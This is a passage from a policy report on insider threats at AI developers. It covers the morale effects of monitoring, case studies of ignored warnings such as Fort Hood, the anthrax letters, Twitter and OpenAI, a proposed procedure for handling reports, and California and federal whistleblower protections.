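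Developers also need a written rule that bans investigators from using the logs to identify people who discuss their pay or report safety problems. US labour law protects employees who discuss working conditions with each other, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A monitoring programme that exposed them would break the law and discourage the warnings a developer most needs.

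#### Morale

In a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed (correlations of about 0.1 for each), and performed no better.

These effects are small, and many of the studies were about employers measuring productivity. Logging who copies model weights is less intrusive than counting someone's keystrokes, so it may bother people less. But AI researchers can easily find another job, so even a mild dislike of surveillance might lead some to leave. A developer could find out by asking departing staff whether monitoring was one of their reasons.

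#### Creating the resentment it looks for

A more serious objection is that surveillance could make loyal employees disgruntled. Thiel and colleagues tested something close to this in *Stripped of Agency* (2022). They gave about 200 US employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers' explanation was that surveillance made people feel less responsible for their conduct.

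Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a training method, and nobody has shown that monitoring causes espionage. But foreign recruiters look for people with grievances, so even a small increase in resentment could help them. In the same research, monitoring had a weaker effect on people who thought their employer treated them fairly, which suggests that fair treatment may reduce this risk.

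The fairness of monitoring depends mostly on whom the company watches and how it treats people it wrongly suspects. The same rules should apply to everyone in a given role, including executives. Monitoring sensitive files closely is also fairer than monitoring particular people. Investigators should check an alert against other records before telling the employee's manager, who may otherwise remember a false alarm when considering the employee for promotion. If investigators find nothing, they should record that the employee was cleared and keep the alert out of the employee's personnel file.

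Using nationality to select people for closer monitoring would be especially damaging, because nearly all the people investigated would be innocent members of one group. The Wire China notes that the US government's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. A developer that repeated this pattern would give honest employees a reason to leave or to avoid its security team. Selecting by nationality would also have been unnecessary in Ding's case, because his uploads, login address and badge scans would have been suspicious for an employee of any nationality.

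## Why warnings about trusted insiders are not acted upon

When someone outside Google reported Linwei Ding's presentation in Beijing, the security team suspended his access within about an hour. Many warnings get a slower response, or none. A warning here means a report about a particular person or a weakness in the controls, made to someone able to act on it.

Warnings about a colleague are usually based on red flags, meaning behaviour or circumstances that may indicate an insider threat. Most such suspicions turn out to be wrong, so whoever receives the warning has to weigh a vague danger against likely harm to the colleague's career. Often the concern never reaches anyone able to make that judgment, because the person who noticed something keeps quiet or tells a manager who knows only part of the story.

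Staff can warn about weak controls without accusing anyone of theft, and a test can usually show whether the warning is correct. If an engineer says that 1,000 people can copy the model weights, the security team can check by counting who has access. These warnings often reach senior people but are not acted on because the repair takes time and money now, while the theft it would prevent may never happen. The executive who must approve the repair may also have accepted the weakness earlier.

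### Bunn and Sagan's study of past disasters

Much of the best work on ignored warnings comes from nuclear security. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects serious mistakes from other fields so that managers of nuclear sites can learn from them. Bunn and Sagan began with a 2011 workshop at Stanford and deliberately looked for cases where something had gone wrong. They drew ten lessons from cases involving intelligence agencies, armed forces, bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers.

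| Lesson | One of their cases or findings |
|---|---|
| Don't assume that only other organisations have insiders | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984, while her security staff were preparing for an attack from outside |
| Don't rely on background checks | In 2004, robbers took £26 million from a Belfast bank after seizing the families of two managers |
| Don't assume that people will read red flags correctly | The US Army kept promoting an officer who openly defended suicide bombers |
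| Don't assume that insiders act alone | Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database |
| Don't rely on a single protection | Testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average |
| Don't ignore culture and resentment | In a study of IT sabotage, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion |
| Remember that insiders know the defences | Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name |
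| Don't assume that staff follow the rules | Guards at a US nuclear site learned in advance where mock attackers would strike |
| Don't look only for malice | A CIA director handled secret files on a computer connected to the internet |
| Prepare to limit the damage | Before the Fukushima accident, a Japanese prefecture replaced a nuclear accident drill with one about heavy snow |

The third lesson is the most relevant to warnings. Bunn and Sagan cite the same study of IT sabotage, which found that 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker, and that their organisations had ignored the signs. According to *Insider threats often ignored*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), the two men were most struck by the "sheer scale of the red flags" that organisations overlooked.

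The 97% figure applies to sabotage, which angry people commit. A thief who hopes for money or a better job has less reason to quarrel with anyone, so colleagues of someone like Ding may see far fewer warning signs.

### Nidal Hasan

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, a base in Texas, and wounded more than 30. A court-martial convicted him of murder in 2013. He had trained for six years, until mid-2009, at the Walter Reed Army Medical Center and the military's medical university. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), the report of their Senate investigation, describes what his colleagues there knew.

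One classmate heard Hasan question whether he could fight other Muslims. A supervisor told him that he was a poor fit for the military and twice tried to persuade him to leave. For a required talk on a psychiatric subject in 2007, he submitted a draft that consisted almost entirely of references to the Koran and suggested that Muslim soldiers might kill their comrades. The director of his training programme considered him lazy and a religious fanatic, and doubted that he should graduate. Hasan revised the talk slightly and passed, partly because the programme had no standards for judging such talks.

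He then got a fellowship because he was the only Army applicant and the Army feared losing the place. In August 2007 another of his talks caused such an uproar that the instructor stopped it after two minutes. Classmates also told superiors that he put his religion above the Constitution he had sworn to defend.

Both of Nidal Hasan's programme directors ranked him in the bottom quarter of his peers, and he sometimes failed to answer the phone when on call. Yet his official evaluations praised his work on Islam and terrorism for its "extraordinary potential to inform national policy". The Army promoted him to major in May 2009.

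The FBI had a separate warning. Almost a year before the shooting, a counterterrorism task force in San Diego found a message in which Hasan asked Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric in Yemen, whether a Muslim soldier who killed fellow soldiers would be a martyr. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studied the case, described what followed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion. San Diego referred the message to the task force in Washington, where Hasan worked. An investigator there spent four hours searching databases, found the glowing evaluations and decided that Hasan was doing research. He did not interview Hasan or anyone who knew him.

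Lieberman and Collins report that the San Diego team thought this inquiry "slim" but dropped the matter to avoid a bureaucratic fight. Sixteen more messages then sat unnoticed in an FBI database because each office thought the other was watching for them. The officers who had heard Hasan's talks and the investigator who had seen the first messages didn't know about each other's evidence.

#### Why nobody stopped him

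Zegart argues that the Army and the FBI failed to act because they were working as they usually did. The Army had only 83% of the medical officers it needed, and psychiatrists were especially scarce during two wars. One official told her that everyone was getting promoted in those years. Removing an officer was slow and tedious, but transferring one was easy. The officer who assigned Hasan to Fort Hood told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst." But according to Lieberman and Collins, some of Hasan's superiors later said he was sent there because a large base had plenty of psychiatrists to keep an eye on him.

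Anyone who knew him only from his paperwork could not see the problem. The evaluation form was mostly yes-or-no boxes, and supervisors had nowhere to record a concern unless they wanted to block a promotion. Commanders kept franker notes on their own staff but threw them away when an officer moved, so each new commander started without them.

The investigator in Washington normally worked on waste and fraud. He looked for evidence of a crime in progress and found none. He also took Hasan's use of his real name as a sign of innocence, because the criminals he was used to dealing with hid their names.

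One officer who had reported Hasan blamed "political correctness" and said some people feared a discrimination complaint. Lieberman and Collins shared that concern, but none of Hasan's superiors gave it as a reason. People seldom admit to such a motive, so the superiors' silence doesn't rule it out. According to CISAC's *U.S. National Security Faces Challenges from Insider Threats and Organizational Rigidity*, Zegart thinks the government's investigations found only some of the causes because they concentrated on political correctness and individual errors. Her view is convincing because the inflated evaluations and discarded notes were normal for officers of any religion.

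### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. According to the National Research Council, the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court has tested the evidence against him.

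CBS News' *Panel* reported that scientists found the spores consistent with those in Ivins's flask but called the link less than definitive. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that some people very close to him believe he was innocent. Even if they are right, we should still ask how he kept his access to anthrax despite several warnings.

The earliest warning about Ivins came from a psychiatrist who saw a dangerous side of him about a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but gave her name on another form. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. A court-authorised panel later concluded that his history would have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax.

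Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar, and Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist who sat on that panel, wrote a chapter about Ivins for a book that Bunn and Sagan edited. Sagan summarised their findings in the discussion published by CISAC. A junior therapist was so worried about Ivins that she asked her boss whether to warn people who might be in danger. The boss asked for a full written report, then didn't read it because it was so long. At the laboratory, a woman Ivins was obsessed with told a manager that she was afraid of him. The manager suggested she work in another part of the building for a while, since Ivins would soon retire.

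Sagan didn't date either report, so they may have come too late to prevent the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. The Army was slow to act even after the attacks. According to CBS News, it granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004 and didn't revoke his access to the strain used in the letters until November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house.

Colleagues explained Ivins's odd behaviour as "Bruce being Bruce". He went to church, volunteered for the Red Cross and was often good company. Some former colleagues interviewed in *The Bruce Ivins I Knew* (Moughty, 2011) remembered him as a goofball and practical joker. He was also good at hiding his obsessions. Schouten said the panel was impressed by his capacity to "wall off" parts of his life (The Washington Times, 2011). His colleagues had seen only a likeable eccentric, whereas the panel could read his psychiatric records and the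 FBI's files together.

### Why people keep quiet and managers hold back

The obstacles to acting on a warning were similar in both cases, even though Hasan's superiors had heard his views for years and Ivins hid much about himself. Most of these obstacles also exist at technology companies.

People trust colleagues they like, and they are usually right to. Sagan said in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that he was stunned by how creatively people reinterpret strong evidence to fit their assumption that someone is loyal. If an AI researcher sends files to a personal account and says she wanted to work at the weekend, a friend on her team will probably believe her.

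Often nobody has all the facts. At an AI developer, a manager may know about a missed promotion, the security team about a large download, and a friend about a job offer abroad. Each fact is unremarkable on its own. Compartmentalising work makes this worse, because it stops people from discussing what a colleague is working on and why she might need a particular file. Bunn and Sagan found the same problem in secretive government organisations.

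Acting on a warning can also delay a manager's work. A worker at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, told Bunn about reporting a colleague who had begun to behave strangely. The colleague had a rare skill in processing uranium, and the plant kept him away from the material for a couple of weeks while it investigated. The boss then rebuked the worker who had made the report for putting the work weeks behind schedule. Bunn expects that the worker will never report anyone again. This is one person's story, but if an AI developer relies on three engineers to rescue a failed training run, their manager has the same reason to ignore a warning about one of them.

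Reporting a colleague can also feel like accusing them of disloyalty or acting on prejudice, and sometimes it is. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused because she didn't want to exclude people from one community. The move might have stopped two of those guards from killing her, but it would have meant treating every Sikh guard as a suspect.

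A report is easier to defend when it describes what someone said or did. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported these remarks. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

Managers may treat the person who gave the warning as the problem. The manager at Fort Detrick proposed moving the frightened woman instead of Ivins. People who warn about weak controls face a different difficulty, because they imply that senior people made poor decisions. Those senior people may reply that the critic doesn't understand the business or is hard to work with, which is occasionally true.

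People also get used to known weaknesses. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and hammered on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months, and the guards had stopped responding.

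### Peiter Zatko at Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security from November 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That summer he sent US regulators a complaint alleging that India's government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents, and that thousands of employees had far more access to the company's live systems than they needed.

In Senate testimony that September, he added that the FBI had told Twitter that at least one Chinese intelligence agent was on its payroll. He said Twitter kept such poor logs that it could rarely find a foreign agent without outside help. He recalled telling an executive he was confident that a foreign agent was working in one of the company's offices. By his account, the executive replied that if Twitter already had one, it hardly mattered if there were more, and that the office should keep growing.

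Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said the company had dismissed Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and called his account a false narrative full of inconsistencies. After the hearing, Twitter said that its hiring was free of foreign influence and that it controlled access to data through background checks, access limits and monitoring.

No court has established whether the alleged Indian and Chinese agents existed. Zatko's complaint about access has stronger support, because Ahmad Abouammo could open private data that his job didn't require. But that was in 2014 and 2015, so it doesn't show how bad Twitter's controls were when Zatko worked there.

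The executive's alleged remark shows how a warning about a person can fail even when someone senior hears it. Zatko couldn't give the executive a name and evidence that would justify a dismissal, and Twitter's poor logs made both hard to find. If a company ignores warnings about its controls, it may therefore be unable to investigate when someone raises a concern about an employee.

### The warnings at OpenAI

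#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to three people cited in the Reuters report carried by NDTV. He sent the memo to some board members later that year, after the breach in which an intruder took details about GPT-4.

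In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a few colleagues and leaders had found the memo useful at first. After he sent it to board members, he said, the company's leaders let him know they were unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said someone from the department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and, by his account, told him the memo was a major reason.

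OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He acknowledged sending a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers for comment, but said that this was normal practice and that he had removed the sensitive parts first. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It also said that, before he joined, it had dealt with the breach and told its board about it.

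Aschenbrenner said that a major security incident a few weeks after he wrote the memo prompted him to approach the board. If OpenAI's dates are right, he must have meant an incident other than the breach or been mistaken about the order of events.

The two explanations for his dismissal could both be partly true. A developer that takes insider threats seriously has to care when an employee sends internal documents to outsiders, even friendly researchers. But it should also expect staff to notice that he received a formal warning for going to the board about security. Whatever OpenAI intended, colleagues who heard his account would have had a reason to keep their own concerns to themselves.

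#### Years of staff complaints

Aschenbrenner was not the only OpenAI employee to raise security concerns. In November 2026, a few weeks after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, Reuters cited five people familiar with the matter who said that employees had been raising them since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and its board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

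The complaints concerned the shared code repository, open chat channels and OpenAI's own tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, which are meant to isolate a model from other systems. Three of the people said employees often modified these tools for their work, and that OpenAI didn't regularly check whether the changes had made the tools less secure.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has had a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, who became head of information security in October 2024.

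This reply describes OpenAI's present security but does not cover what leaders did about the earlier complaints. Still, "ignored" is probably too strong. OpenAI has restricted access to some projects, appointed Stuckey and moved engineers to security work, and the complaints may have contributed to any of these decisions. The five people's account supports the narrower criticism that leaders heard the warnings but acted more slowly than the employees thought safe. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people who thought OpenAI had handled their concerns well had less reason to speak to a reporter.

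### How much of this is hindsight

Bunn and Sagan's method leaves out organisations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm, and the many angry, eccentric or devout employees who never hurt anyone. The 97% figure is the share of saboteurs who had worried somebody, but a manager needs to know what share of employees who cause worry become saboteurs. If one harmless employee in ten worries a supervisor at some point, nearly everyone who causes concern will be harmless because saboteurs are so rare, which is also why most monitoring alerts are wrong.

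That one in ten looks low given how common many of the published warning signs are. Security Magazine lists a failed bid for promotion, disappointed career hopes and work at unusual hours as warning signs of data theft, and stress, disorganisation and missed deadlines as warning signs of carelessness. It also singles out people aged 35 to 45. Many research teams would show several of these signs in the month before a launch.

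More scholarly work can have the same flaw. In a 2015 article for the CIA's journal, excerpted by beSpacific, Shaw and Sellers studied people who had committed insider attacks to look for a common path to such attacks. This method can show how the attackers came to act, but not how many of their colleagues started down the same path and turned back.

Accounts given after an attack are also less reliable because they depend on memory. Two officers described Hasan as a "ticking time bomb", and Lieberman and Collins used the phrase in the title of their report. But their footnotes trace it to interviews that a Pentagon review conducted after the shooting, and the interviews don't show that anyone used those words beforehand. Documents from the time, such as Hasan's draft talks, the false evaluations of him and his first message to al-Awlaki, are better evidence.

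Official reviews differ in how strongly they conclude that earlier action would have helped. The panel on Ivins concluded that the anthrax attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", according to KUNC's *Report Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). An intelligence review of Fort Hood said only that missed opportunities "could have increased the odds" of detecting Hasan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

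A stricter rule on psychiatric history would have kept Ivins away from anthrax, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the letters. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that a profile of a bioterrorist exists. The rule would also have excluded harmless scientists and encouraged others to avoid treatment or lie about it.

#### What survives

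The claim that managers can use red flags to predict who will do harm is therefore weak. Bunn and Sagan's account of how organisations mishandle warnings is stronger, because much of it would hold even if nobody had been hurt. For example, the Army's evaluation forms hid the poor performance of harmless officers as well as Hasan's. The boss at Y-12 was wrong to rebuke his worker even if the colleague posed no danger.

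A warning that is probably mistaken can still justify a check that takes little effort. Even without predicting a murder, the investigator in Washington could have called one of Hasan's supervisors, and the people vetting Ivins could have contacted the psychiatrist he had named.

Warnings about controls are less subject to hindsight bias, because a tester can confirm a weakness before anyone exploits it. Judging which weaknesses a company should have repaired first is harder, because every large company has a long list of them and the public mostly hears about those that somebody reported before a disaster. Several former OpenAI employees said the hidden recorder didn't surprise them, but the complaints they described were about code, documents and test systems. Fixing all of those problems would not have kept a recorder out of a conference room.

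The evidence is also thin. Peters reviewed *Insider Threats*, the book from Bunn and Sagan's project, and praised its five studies but wanted more cases. None of the five was about an AI developer, so the parallels here rest on similar incentives and on disputed accounts from Twitter and OpenAI.

#### A study that could settle it

To measure how well warnings about staff predict harm, researchers would have to collect them before anyone knew the outcome. Several organisations could record each report about a colleague as it arrived, including what the witness had seen, who received the report and what the recipient did. Researchers would then follow the reported employees, and unreported colleagues in the same jobs, for perhaps five years.

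If one employee in 1,000 is a threat, such a study would need about 100,000 employees to include about 100 threats, so AI developers would have to pool their records with banks and defence contractors. Researchers could instead count something more common, such as confirmed unauthorised copying. They would also have to allow for successful interventions, because a warning that leads a company to prevent a theft can look like a false alarm afterwards.

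Researchers could use old cases to test whether red flags stood out before the insider was caught. For each case, they would collect the files of the insider and 20 colleagues who held the same job at the same time, and remove everything written after the offence came to light. Experienced investigators would then try to pick out the insider. If they did no better than chance, the red flags in those files were mostly hindsight.

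To check whether it acts on warnings about weak controls, a developer could ask outside testers to try to exploit every weakness that staff reported in one year, then record how long the confirmed ones took to repair. It could have results within a year or two because it wouldn't have to wait for a theft.

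## Receiving a warning and deciding what to do

A good procedure makes a warning less likely to stop with someone who has too little information or authority to act on it, or who has a reason to ignore it. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, and its time limits are suggestions. The evidence for its steps comes from past failures, expert guides and reforms that followed attacks. This evidence is clearer about how warnings get lost than about how much a procedure would help.

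Gardner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon recommend a formal insider risk programme, but their collection of incidents includes only people whom a court convicted or found liable. The collection therefore can't show how many innocent employees such a programme would investigate.

### Warnings about a person

#### 1. Offer several places to report

Employees should be able to report a concern to a manager, the security team, the personnel department or an anonymous channel. All reports should reach the same group within a day, so that one unhelpful manager can't stop them, as one did at Fort Detrick. Research by PERSEREC suggests that people hesitate to report coworkers because they feel loyal to them, fear retaliation or assume somebody else will do it. Many also don't know what to report or to whom.

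Colleagues can notice things that monitoring software misses. In a PERSEREC study of insiders who took sensitive material, 73% used no technology to remove it. The most common method was to hide it in a bag or clothing, and eleven people memorised it. The share who used no technology would probably be lower at an AI developer, where most secrets are digital.

A one-page form is enough if it covers what the person saw or heard, when, and who else might know. A busy manager may never read a longer report, as happened with the therapist's report on Bruce Ivins.

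#### 2. Bring the facts to one small group

The group needs someone from security, someone from personnel, a lawyer and the manager of the employee concerned. It keeps a single list of cases, so a second report about the same person is filed with the first. This prevents the failure in Nidal Hasan's case, where the Army and the FBI each had evidence that the other lacked.

Gardner and colleagues want eight functions to contribute to an insider threat programme, including software engineers and the people responsible for particular data. If all eight joined every case, a false suspicion would spread quickly. The group handling a case can instead ask an engineer whether a download makes sense without saying who made it.

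The US government made similar changes after its own failures. Chelsea Manning's leaks to WikiLeaks led to a 2011 executive order that required agencies with classified information to run insider threat programmes. Standards issued the next year required them to bring together security, personnel and computer records. After a contractor killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, the Defense Department created a centre to pool warnings. These reforms show what officials thought had gone wrong, but such attacks are too rare to tell whether the reforms prevented any.

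The manager supplies facts but shouldn't have a veto, because losing an engineer for two weeks would delay the team's work. A warning about an executive or a member of the group should go to a named board member instead.

#### 3. Keep a written record

On the day a warning arrives, someone should open a record with the witness's own words, then add each check, each decision and the name of everyone who reads it. Without a lasting record, a new manager won't know about earlier warnings, as happened with Hasan's commanders. The company should delete unsupported reports after perhaps two years, because a permanent file of rumours would be unfair and tempting to misuse.

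#### 4. Make a first decision within two working days

The group decides what to do now, which is much easier than deciding whether someone is guilty. If the person could copy model weights or erase logs, the group should decide within hours whether to pause that access. A deadline prevents a report from waiting while each office assumes another is dealing with it, which is what happened to Hasan's later messages.

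The group can decide quickly and still keep the case open. Google closed its first case on Linwei Ding before searching his earlier uploads. Before closing a case, the group should check the person's past year of uploads, recent login locations and declared outside interests, and speak to someone who knows their work.

#### 5. Choose a proportionate response

| Response | When it fits | Precaution |
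|---|---|---|
| Watch | An odd event with a likely innocent explanation | Set an end date and look only at work records |
| Talk | The records don't explain the event | Save the logs first |
| Offer help | Debt, illness, threats or a grievance | Don't treat accepting help as a confession |
| Narrow access | Unexplained behaviour by someone who can open the most valuable material | Set a review date |
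| Suspend | Independent evidence of copying, sabotage or serious lies | Keep paying the person, and close accounts and lock devices at the same moment |
| Refer to the FBI | Evidence of a crime or of contact with a foreign intelligence service | Ask agents before confronting the person |

The mild responses matter because a manager whose only options are to ignore a warning or ruin a career will usually ignore the warning. The Army's evaluation form left Hasan's supervisors with much the same choice.

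A conversation can also correct a mistaken suspicion. PERSEREC gives the example of an employee with slurred speech and poor balance, who may be drunk or may have diabetes and low blood sugar. Some indirect evidence also favors offering help. Gardner and colleagues report that insiders misbehave less where employees feel supported, but this is only a correlation, and it may arise because resentful people feel less supported.

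The company's lawyer should know whom to call at the local FBI office before there is a case to refer. Agents will need the logs, untouched copies of the devices, and an explanation of which files are secret and why. The company can also report a suspicious outsider without accusing the employee whom the outsider approached.

#### 6. Record why each case closed

A stranger should be able to check the reason, as with "server records show that the files never left the company". "He explained it convincingly" isn't enough, since a thief might also be convincing. Someone who didn't work on the case reads the reason, and an auditor reopens a random sample of cases every few months. These checks would have caught the weakness in Google's first inquiry, which relied on Ding's answers and a signed statement.

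#### 7. Answer the person who reported

The person who gave the warning should get a reply within two days, then monthly updates until the case closes. The final update can say that the company investigated and acted where necessary, without giving private details. Without replies and updates, people may conclude that reporting achieves nothing, or gets them into trouble, as it did for the worker at Y-12. PERSEREC recommends showing staff what comes of reports and never punishing them for making one. California already requires large AI developers to send monthly updates on certain anonymous reports, according to the text of the law on FindLaw.

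### An invented example

Ruth, an engineer, copies three times her usual amount of training code to another of the company's servers on a Sunday night, and the monitoring software flags it. The same week, a colleague tells the personnel department that an unfamiliar consulting firm has offered Ruth money for an "industry overview".

Suppose that one engineer in 1,000 is a threat, and that each signal is ten times as common among threats as among innocent engineers. Either signal alone raises the probability that Ruth is a threat from 0.1% to about 1%. If the signals are independent, the two together raise it to about 9%.

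When nobody combines the reports, the security team assumes the engineer is busy and closes the alert. The personnel department makes a note about outside work to raise at her next review. Both decisions are reasonable if the chance that she is a threat is 1%.

A joint group would instead save the logs, check whether anything left the company and pause Ruth's access to unrelated projects for a few days. Then her manager and someone from personnel would ask her about both events. Among 100 engineers with the same two signals, about 91 would be innocent, so the response has to be tolerable for an innocent person.

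Ruth says that the old server was about to close and that she turned down the consulting firm. The group finds the closure notice, sees that two teammates moved their code the same night, and reads her refusal. It closes the case and asks whether the firm has approached anyone else. If the server had been copying files to a personal account, or Ruth had denied hearing from the firm, the group would have had reason to suspend her.

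#### What the company owes Ruth

The company should restore Ruth's access the same day and tell her in writing that it has cleared her. It should also tell everyone who knew about the suspicion, including the manager who decides her next promotion. If the pause made her miss a deadline, her evaluation should say that the delay wasn't her fault. She should be able to read a summary of the case, add a correction and complain to someone outside the group.

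Her colleague deserves protection as well. The report was accurate, and Ruth's innocence doesn't make it malicious.

### Warnings about weak controls

A warning that too many people can copy the weights should go to the security team and doesn't require investigating anyone. The team should try to reproduce the weakness within a week. If the weakness is real, the team records it, with a named owner and a repair date, in a risk register, a list that ranks problems by likelihood and impact.

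Some repairs will have to wait for lack of money. But somebody has to decide openly to leave a weakness in place, and it shouldn't be the executive whose budget would pay for the repair. The head of information security could accept minor risks, but only the chief executive should accept a weakness that exposes model weights or the most valuable research, in writing and for no more than 90 days at a time.

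The board should be told immediately if one person acting alone could copy the weights, or if the chief executive accepts a serious risk. It can review the other overdue repairs every quarter. An employee who thinks management made the wrong decision should be able to write to the board without being disciplined. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI disciplined him for doing so.

Executives can't simply accept some weaknesses, because leaving them unfixed could break the law. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". If a developer doesn't comply with its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. A lawyer should therefore compare every confirmed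 weakness with the published framework before anyone signs off on accepting it.

#### Testing a repair with simulated insiders

A simulated insider is a tester who gets the same accounts, badge and knowledge as a real employee and then tries to steal something harmless. The developer plants a dummy copy of the weights, a fake release plan and an invented training method with distinctive wording. Testers play roles such as a researcher, a contractor, an administrator or someone who has just resigned. They have written permission and a rule for when to stop, and only two or three people at the company know the test dates.

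The test should measure whether the tester got the file out, how long the first alert took, how long someone took to read it, and whether the response group met in time. A repair may block the tester's method while alerts still go unread, which would leave the company exposed to other methods.

The engineers who built the repair shouldn't design the test. After the original route fails, testers should try close variations, such as compressing the file or sending it in pieces. Ten failed attempts are limited evidence that the repair works, because a tester with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about one time in 20. Ruling out a 5% chance of success on each attempt with the same confidence takes about 60 attempts, so the company should automate the methods that a program can repeat.

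Testers can also check the reporting procedure by submitting a warning about a fictional employee and seeing who answers. Tempting real staff with bribes is much riskier for morale, and a developer should do it rarely, if at all.

### Legal protection for people who warn

#### California

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, added to an older law that protects employees of any company who report legal violations. Together, the two laws give the most protection to people who can point to a broken rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee can report a breach of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, to the government or to a manager with authority over them.

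Reporting a danger that breaks no rule is harder. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights that leads to death, injury or property damage. The institute thinks this definition might cover everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The danger must also be "catastrophic", meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and in one of a few specified ways.

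| Warning | California law | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|
| The developer breaks a security promise in its framework | Protects all employees | Would protect staff and contractors if the lapse could allow theft |
| Someone could steal weights, but no promise is broken | Protects covered employees who reasonably believe a catastrophe could follow | Would protect staff and contractors |
| Research methods are open to too many people | Usually no protection | Unclear, because the bill refers to AI systems |
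| Release plans are open to too many people | Usually no protection | Usually no protection |

So a warning about a security weakness is sometimes protected. A vague framework gives staff less protection because it makes fewer promises they can cite. Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of insiders who could request access to weights had the same effect, because a warning about those people wouldn't have described a broken promise.

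SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors. An analysis by the California Assembly lists removing them among the amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late changes narrowed who qualified. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, though the employee can also sue.

A covered employee who sues must show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the warning. That rule matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing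 had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with directors every quarter. But the law doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee can use the channel in good faith and still lack protection from retaliation if a court finds their belief unreasonable.

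#### Federal law

No federal law in force in late 2026 specifically protects people who warn about AI security, but some general laws help. It is a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, which covers telling the FBI about a trade secret theft. Employees of publicly traded companies are also protected when they report shareholder fraud, which might include reporting a false statement to investors about security.

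The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go much further, protecting reports of any security lapse that could let someone acquire leading AI technology, by theft or otherwise. It would cover current and former staff and contractors, allow reports to Congress, and entitle people who win their cases to reinstatement and double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

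Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill doesn't mention immigration status, so an employer could still threaten a foreign employee's visa. The bill may also leave out researchers at independent organisations that test a developer's models.

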